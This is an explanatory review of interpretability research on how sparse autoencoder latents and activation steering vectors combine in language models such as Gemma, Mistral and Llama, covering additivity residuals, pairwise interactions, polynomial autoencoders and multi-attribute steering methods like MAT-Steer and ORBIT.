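Many of the residuals were small. In the main comparison, which covered six behaviours at one fairly late layer of Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the median residuals ranged from 1.5 to 8.2 percent. At the earliest layers tested, they ranged from 11 to 32 percent. The residual fell between the early and late layers in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was copying a name in Llama, where it rose from 20 to 26 percent. We would expect a fall even if the latents were no better in late layers, because fewer nonlinear steps remain before the output.

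The low residuals might also have little to do with the latents' directions, since any directions in the same part of activation space might combine just as simply. To check this, Ma and colleagues used a random rotation to mix the 16 contributions into 16 new vectors with the same sum and span. They then removed subsets of the new vectors instead of the original contributions.

The learned directions had a lower median residual than the rotated directions in all 18 comparisons. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the medians were 0.022 and 0.120. The gap was smallest for number comparison in Mistral, where they were 0.065 and 0.066. This suggests that researchers could also select directions by how simply their effects combine.

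Part of the gap may come from the kind of activation each test produces. Removing a latent sets its activation to zero, which is common in normal use. Removing a rotated vector changes all 16 latents at once. Removing a random subset of rotated vectors leaves roughly a third of the latents with an activation that is negative or above its original value, according to a short calculation. Both tests change the activations by the same amount on average, but the later layers may respond less predictably to these unusual mixtures.

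Adding pairs to the formula improved the predictions in all 18 main settings. Ma and colleagues scored each formula by its rank agreement, which is 1 if the formula orders the test subsets correctly by their effect on the output. The average rose from 0.978 for the first-order formula, which uses only separate effects, to 0.996 for the pairwise formula. They also used each formula to choose the subset with the highest output. The first-order formula's choices fell short of the highest output by an average of 2.7 percent of the available range, and the pairwise formula's choices by 0.5 percent.

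A formula with 137 coefficients might do better only because it is more flexible. To check this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pairs with 120 triples chosen at random from the 560 possible. This formula did worse than the pairwise one in every setting. The pairs explained 87 percent of what the separate effects had missed for subject–verb agreement in Mistral, but only 28 percent for comparing numbers in Gemma. These percentages are rough, because the pairwise formula's error was still falling noticeably as the researchers added more subsets to the fit.

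The accuracy of the prediction also depends on the size of the change. When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. This is consistent with a smooth function being closer to linear over a shorter distance.

In a comparison of six dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 3 1B, those that reconstructed activations better showed no sign of having more additive latents. Reconstruction quality hardly correlated with how often the first-order formula predicted the wrong direction of change. The residual correlated with these mistakes at 0.27 to 0.43, but some correlation was inevitable because both measures come from the same predictions.

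### Sixteen latents at one position

Real activations may contain hundreds of active features, and additivity seems to weaken as the set grows. In Gemma 3 1B, going from 6 latents to 20 raised the residual from 4.6 to 8.7 percent for comparing numbers and from 2.1 to 3.2 percent for copying. These increases are modest, but we can't safely extrapolate from them to 300 latents, which would also form more than 370 times as many pairs as there were in this experiment.

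All the other latents kept their original activations. If one of the 16 matters only because a latent outside the set is active, that interaction shows up as a separate effect. The same applies to features at other tokens. Attention multiplies features at one token by features at another, but when only one of the two can change, its effect looks additive. The residuals therefore measure only interactions within the chosen set, for one prompt and one output, and may miss most of the interactions in the model.

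### Why steering is harder to predict

Separate effects predicted the joint effect much less accurately when Ma and colleagues steered with latents instead of removing them. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B, each from a dictionary for a different layer, and kept the published strengths. For each of 1,024 combinations, they measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. They fitted the formulas to half the combinations and tested them on the rest.

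The first-order formula had a rank agreement of 0.587 and left 64 percent of the variation unexplained. Adding pairs raised the agreement to 0.779 and reduced the unexplained share to 39 percent. When each subject was taken separately, pairs improved the ranking in 10 of the 14 but made it worse in the other four. In law, for example, the agreement fell from 0.51 to 0.42. Each subject had only 100 questions, so a single changed answer moved the accuracy by one percentage point, which makes small effects hard to estimate.

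Differences between the experiments could explain this result. Removal takes away something the model has just computed, while steering can add a feature that doesn't suit the text, at a strength that later layers rarely receive. Steering also acted at 16 different layers, whereas all the removals happened at the same layer. A vector added at layer 12 changes what the next layers compute, so the vector for layer 14 is added to an activation that the first vector has already altered.

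The two experiments also measured different outputs. One measured the difference between two scores, which changes smoothly, and the other measured whether each answer was right or wrong. Two vectors whose effects on the scores are perfectly additive can each be too weak to change an answer alone but change it together, so they interact when measured by right answers but not when measured by scores. Averaging over 1,400 questions reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

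Ma and colleagues changed all these conditions at once, so we can't tell how much each contributes. But the number of vectors seems to matter. In a smaller run with 384 combinations, the unexplained share was 26 percent for 6 steering vectors and 79 percent for 20, although the share did not rise at every step.

### Do features multiply inside the activation?

In these experiments, the latents' contributions add up at the chosen layer, and any interaction arises later. But features could also combine nonlinearly while the network is building the activation vector. In that case, the vector for a text about Starbucks would not be the sum of a "star" part and a "coffee" part, and an ordinary dictionary would need a separate latent for Starbucks.

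Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, designed a sparse autoencoder that can represent such combinations. Its encoder is the usual one, but its decoder also includes products of latent activations:

ĥ = c + Σ zᵢdᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼdᵢⱼ + Σ zᵢzⱼzₖdᵢⱼₖ

The direction dᵢⱼ appears in the reconstruction only when latents i and j are both active. If "star" has an activation of 2 and "coffee" an activation of 3, the pair adds 6 times its direction to the reconstruction, and that direction could represent the Starbucks brand. A dictionary with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, far too many to learn separately, so the decoder builds all the pair directions from a small set of shared components.

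Koromilas and colleagues trained this decoder on four language models with up to 2 billion parameters, using three standard ways of enforcing sparsity. They tested how well the best single latent detected a concept in a text. Across the 12 combinations of model and sparsity method, the average F1 score was about 8 percentage points higher than for ordinary autoencoders. The gain was largest in GPT-2 and smallest in Gemma 2 2B.

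This shows that product terms can help an autoencoder learn better detectors, but it is much weaker evidence that the models themselves multiply features. Adding products raised the reconstruction error slightly in seven of the 12 combinations, left it the same in two and lowered it in three. If the activations contained a lot of structure that no sum of the latents could capture, the products should have improved the reconstructions.

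The strength of the learned pairs had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two latents were active at once, so the pairs do not simply record which latents occur together. Koromilas and colleagues also asked a language model to rate 70,000 of the stronger pairs, and about 12 percent scored above 0.9 for matching the concept that the two latents would suggest together. A high rating means the combination makes sense to the rater, but GPT-2 might still not use it.

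In a further test, they steered GPT-2 towards 27 combined concepts, such as the Keystone pipeline from "Canada" and "oil". The new dictionary's directions promoted the intended word more than an ordinary dictionary's did in 21 cases. The researchers added only the two latents' own directions, dᵢ + dⱼ, and left out the product term, so the result is evidence that the individual directions are better but doesn't test the interactions.

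Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, looked for nonlinear combinations in the part of the activation that a dictionary misses. The experiments used a middle layer of the open language model OpenLLaMA-3B. Claflin first trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder, then trained a second module to predict the autoencoder's errors from its latents. One part of this module computes a weighted sum of the latents, and the other uses products of pairs of latents.

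The module reduced the error by 23 percent, but its linear part, the weighted sum, supplied 95.5 percent of the correction, and its nonlinear part, the products, only 4.5 percent. A better ordinary dictionary might have supplied the linear part without the module. When Claflin trained the autoencoder and the module together, the error was 41 percent lower than for an ordinary autoencoder. Claflin also replaced the model's activations with reconstructions and measured how far its predictions moved from the original ones. The linear part alone reduced this divergence by 50.9 percent and the nonlinear part alone by 8.6 percent. Together they reduced it by 51.9 percent, only about one percentage point more than the linear part alone.

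Claflin also tested whether the nonlinear module affects behaviour. A second autoencoder divided the module's internal activations into 7,500 units, and Claflin chose the one whose activation differed most across formal, informal, emotional and neutral texts. Setting this unit to different values changed the scores of formal and emotional words in a way that their separate effects did not explain (p = 0.027). If there were no interaction, about one test in 37 would still give a result at least this strong. The result also comes from one hand-picked unit in one layer, so it justifies further study but is not firm evidence that such units are common.

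### Adding several steering vectors

Predicting joint effects matters when someone wants a model to do several things at once, such as answer briefly and in German. The simplest approach is to find a steering vector for each property and add them all. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues added several vectors at one place in the model and found that they mostly interfered with each other. In 2025, Stolfo and colleagues successfully combined two instructions by adding each vector at a different layer, but only in a small test on a single model.

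Some of the interference is easy to predict from how much the vectors overlap. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured the overlaps between vectors for five tones of voice in Llama 3.2 3B. At one layer, the unit vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a dot product of −0.45. Adding one unit of each therefore raises the reading along either of them by only 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. To raise both readings by a full unit, we would need to add 1.82 units of each vector. Their sum would have a length of 1.9, compared with 1.4 for perpendicular vectors, so adding it would be more likely to damage the text.

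Vectors can also reinforce each other. The vectors for "casual" and "empathetic" had a dot product of 0.46, so adding either one raises the projection onto the other. In a set of vectors for personality traits, the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at one layer, so it would dominate the sum if the vectors were added without rescaling.

### Why perpendicular vectors can still interact

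If the vectors are made perpendicular, adding one doesn't change the reading along another, but they can still interact strongly in a nonlinear network. Overlap alone doesn't cause interaction either, since even two identical vectors have additive effects in a linear network.

For small pushes u and v, the interaction is approximately

u · Hv

where H is the matrix of the output's second derivatives at the starting activation. This matrix describes how a push along one direction changes the effect of a push along another. The ordinary dot product u · v doesn't appear in the formula.

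Suppose the output is x times y, the product of an activation's two coordinates, and we start from (0, 0). Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) leaves the output at 0, but adding both gives 1 × 1 = 1, so the entire effect of these perpendicular vectors comes from their interaction. For another perpendicular pair, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the first vector changes the output by 0.5 and the second by −0.5. Adding both gives (1.41, 0), where the output is 0, as the separate effects predict. Whether directions interact therefore depends on how they line up with the later computation, so rotating a set of directions can change its additivity residual.

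In a transformer, perpendicular vectors can also interact through normalisation and attention, and they may overlap once the next layer has transformed them.

### Perpendicular vectors, gates and rotations

*Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAT-Steer, which learns all the steering vectors together and penalises overlap between them to make them closer to perpendicular. It also learns a gate for each vector, which uses the activation at each token to set the vector's strength between 0 and 1. Two further penalties keep the gates near 0 at tokens that need no correction.

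They steered Llama 3.1 8B to be more truthful, less toxic and less biased at the same time. Accuracy rose from 49.9 to 61.9 percent on a test of truthfulness, from 48.1 to 57.6 percent on toxicity, and from 51.8 to 60.3 percent on bias. Without the penalty on overlap, which pushes the vectors toward being perpendicular, accuracy on the truthfulness test was 2.2 points lower, at 59.7 percent. Dropping either penalty on the gates lowered it more, by about 4 points for one and 4.6 for the other. Deciding where to apply each vector seems to have mattered more for this test than removing the overlap between them.

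The gates became selective. On toxic text, the gate for the toxicity vector averaged 0.61 and the other gates averaged 0.14. On neutral text, all of them stayed near 0.1.

ORBIT, Ghasemi and colleagues' method, replaces addition with a rotation and needs no training. It first finds a small subspace that contains the directions for all the chosen properties. At each token, it rotates the part of the activation inside the subspace towards a mixture of the directions whose readings are negative. If two properties have perpendicular directions and readings of −3 and −4, the mixture points along (0.6, 0.8), and the rotation turns (−3, −4) into (3, 4). Both readings become positive, and the activation's length stays the same. Some activations have only a small part inside the subspace, so the method can also add a small push.

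Ghasemi and colleagues had a language model rate the answers from 0 to 10 on each intended tone. In Llama 3.2 3B, plain addition raised the average score by 1.95 points for one tone, 0.66 for two and 0.27 for three. ORBIT raised it by 2.31, 0.88 and 0.57. The gains shrink partly because of the scoring, since unsteered answers scored higher when there were more tones to judge. In the two larger models, plain addition had a slightly higher average than ORBIT for three tones, but ORBIT did better on a measure that is positive only if every tone improves.

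### Strength, layer and context

Kang and colleagues argue that plain addition had often failed because researchers used the wrong layer or strength. They tested four models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They tried each vector alone at four layers and five strengths to find its best settings, then combined vectors by adding each at its own best layer.

The best layer depended on the property. Vectors for changing the language of the answer worked best in earlier layers and almost never worked at the last layer tested, whatever their strength. The vector for concise answers usually worked best at the second-earliest of the four layers. Putting both vectors at the same layer would therefore have weakened at least one of them, even if they didn't interact.

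Kang and colleagues report that adding the language and conciseness vectors, each at its own layer and strength, changed both properties. The combination became less reliable at later layers, where the two vectors overlapped more. The overlap may have caused this, but so may the change of layer. Successful steering also doesn't guarantee a good answer. One of their successful examples is a short German reply about vaccination with obvious grammatical mistakes.

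Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) make the steering strength depend on the context in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*. Like MAT-Steer, their method uses gates, but it keeps the steering directions fixed and acts at every layer. Each gate computes the strength as w · h + b, where h is the current activation and w and b are learned during training. They paired nine languages with 14 behavioural directions, such as formal or humorous, in nine models. Their score combines success at each property with the answer's relevance, and is low if any of these is low.

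| Method | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| ORBIT | 48.2 |
| Constant strengths, tuned separately | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Prompt asking for both properties | 72.4 |
| Second gate trained with the first one fixed | 78.3 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

Gates trained together scored 17.7 points higher than gates trained separately, although both used the same directions. A gate trained alone is never trained on activations that another vector has already changed, so it can set the wrong strength when both vectors are applied. Joint training corrects for this, but it also uses example answers that show both properties at once, so some of the gain may come from more suitable training data. ORBIT did no better than constant addition here, so its advantage on tones does not seem to carry over to this task.

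The effect on general knowledge is a clearer sign of interaction. In two Llama models, average accuracy on standard knowledge tests was 70.7 percent without steering. Constant steering with one vector lowered it by 8.4 points, to 62.3 percent. Two vectors lowered it by 29.1 points, to 41.6 percent, which is much more than twice the loss from one. Gates trained together kept accuracy at 63.9 percent.

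These results need not conflict with those of Kang and colleagues. The constant method in this comparison adds every vector at every layer with the same strength, while Kang and colleagues added each vector at only one chosen layer. Two vectors added at every layer can interact in many more places. Training gates together avoids much of the damage, but researchers have to repeat the training for each new combination. The largest combinations in these steering studies contain five properties, which form 10 pairs, whereas the 16 steering vectors that Ma and colleagues tested form 120 pairs.
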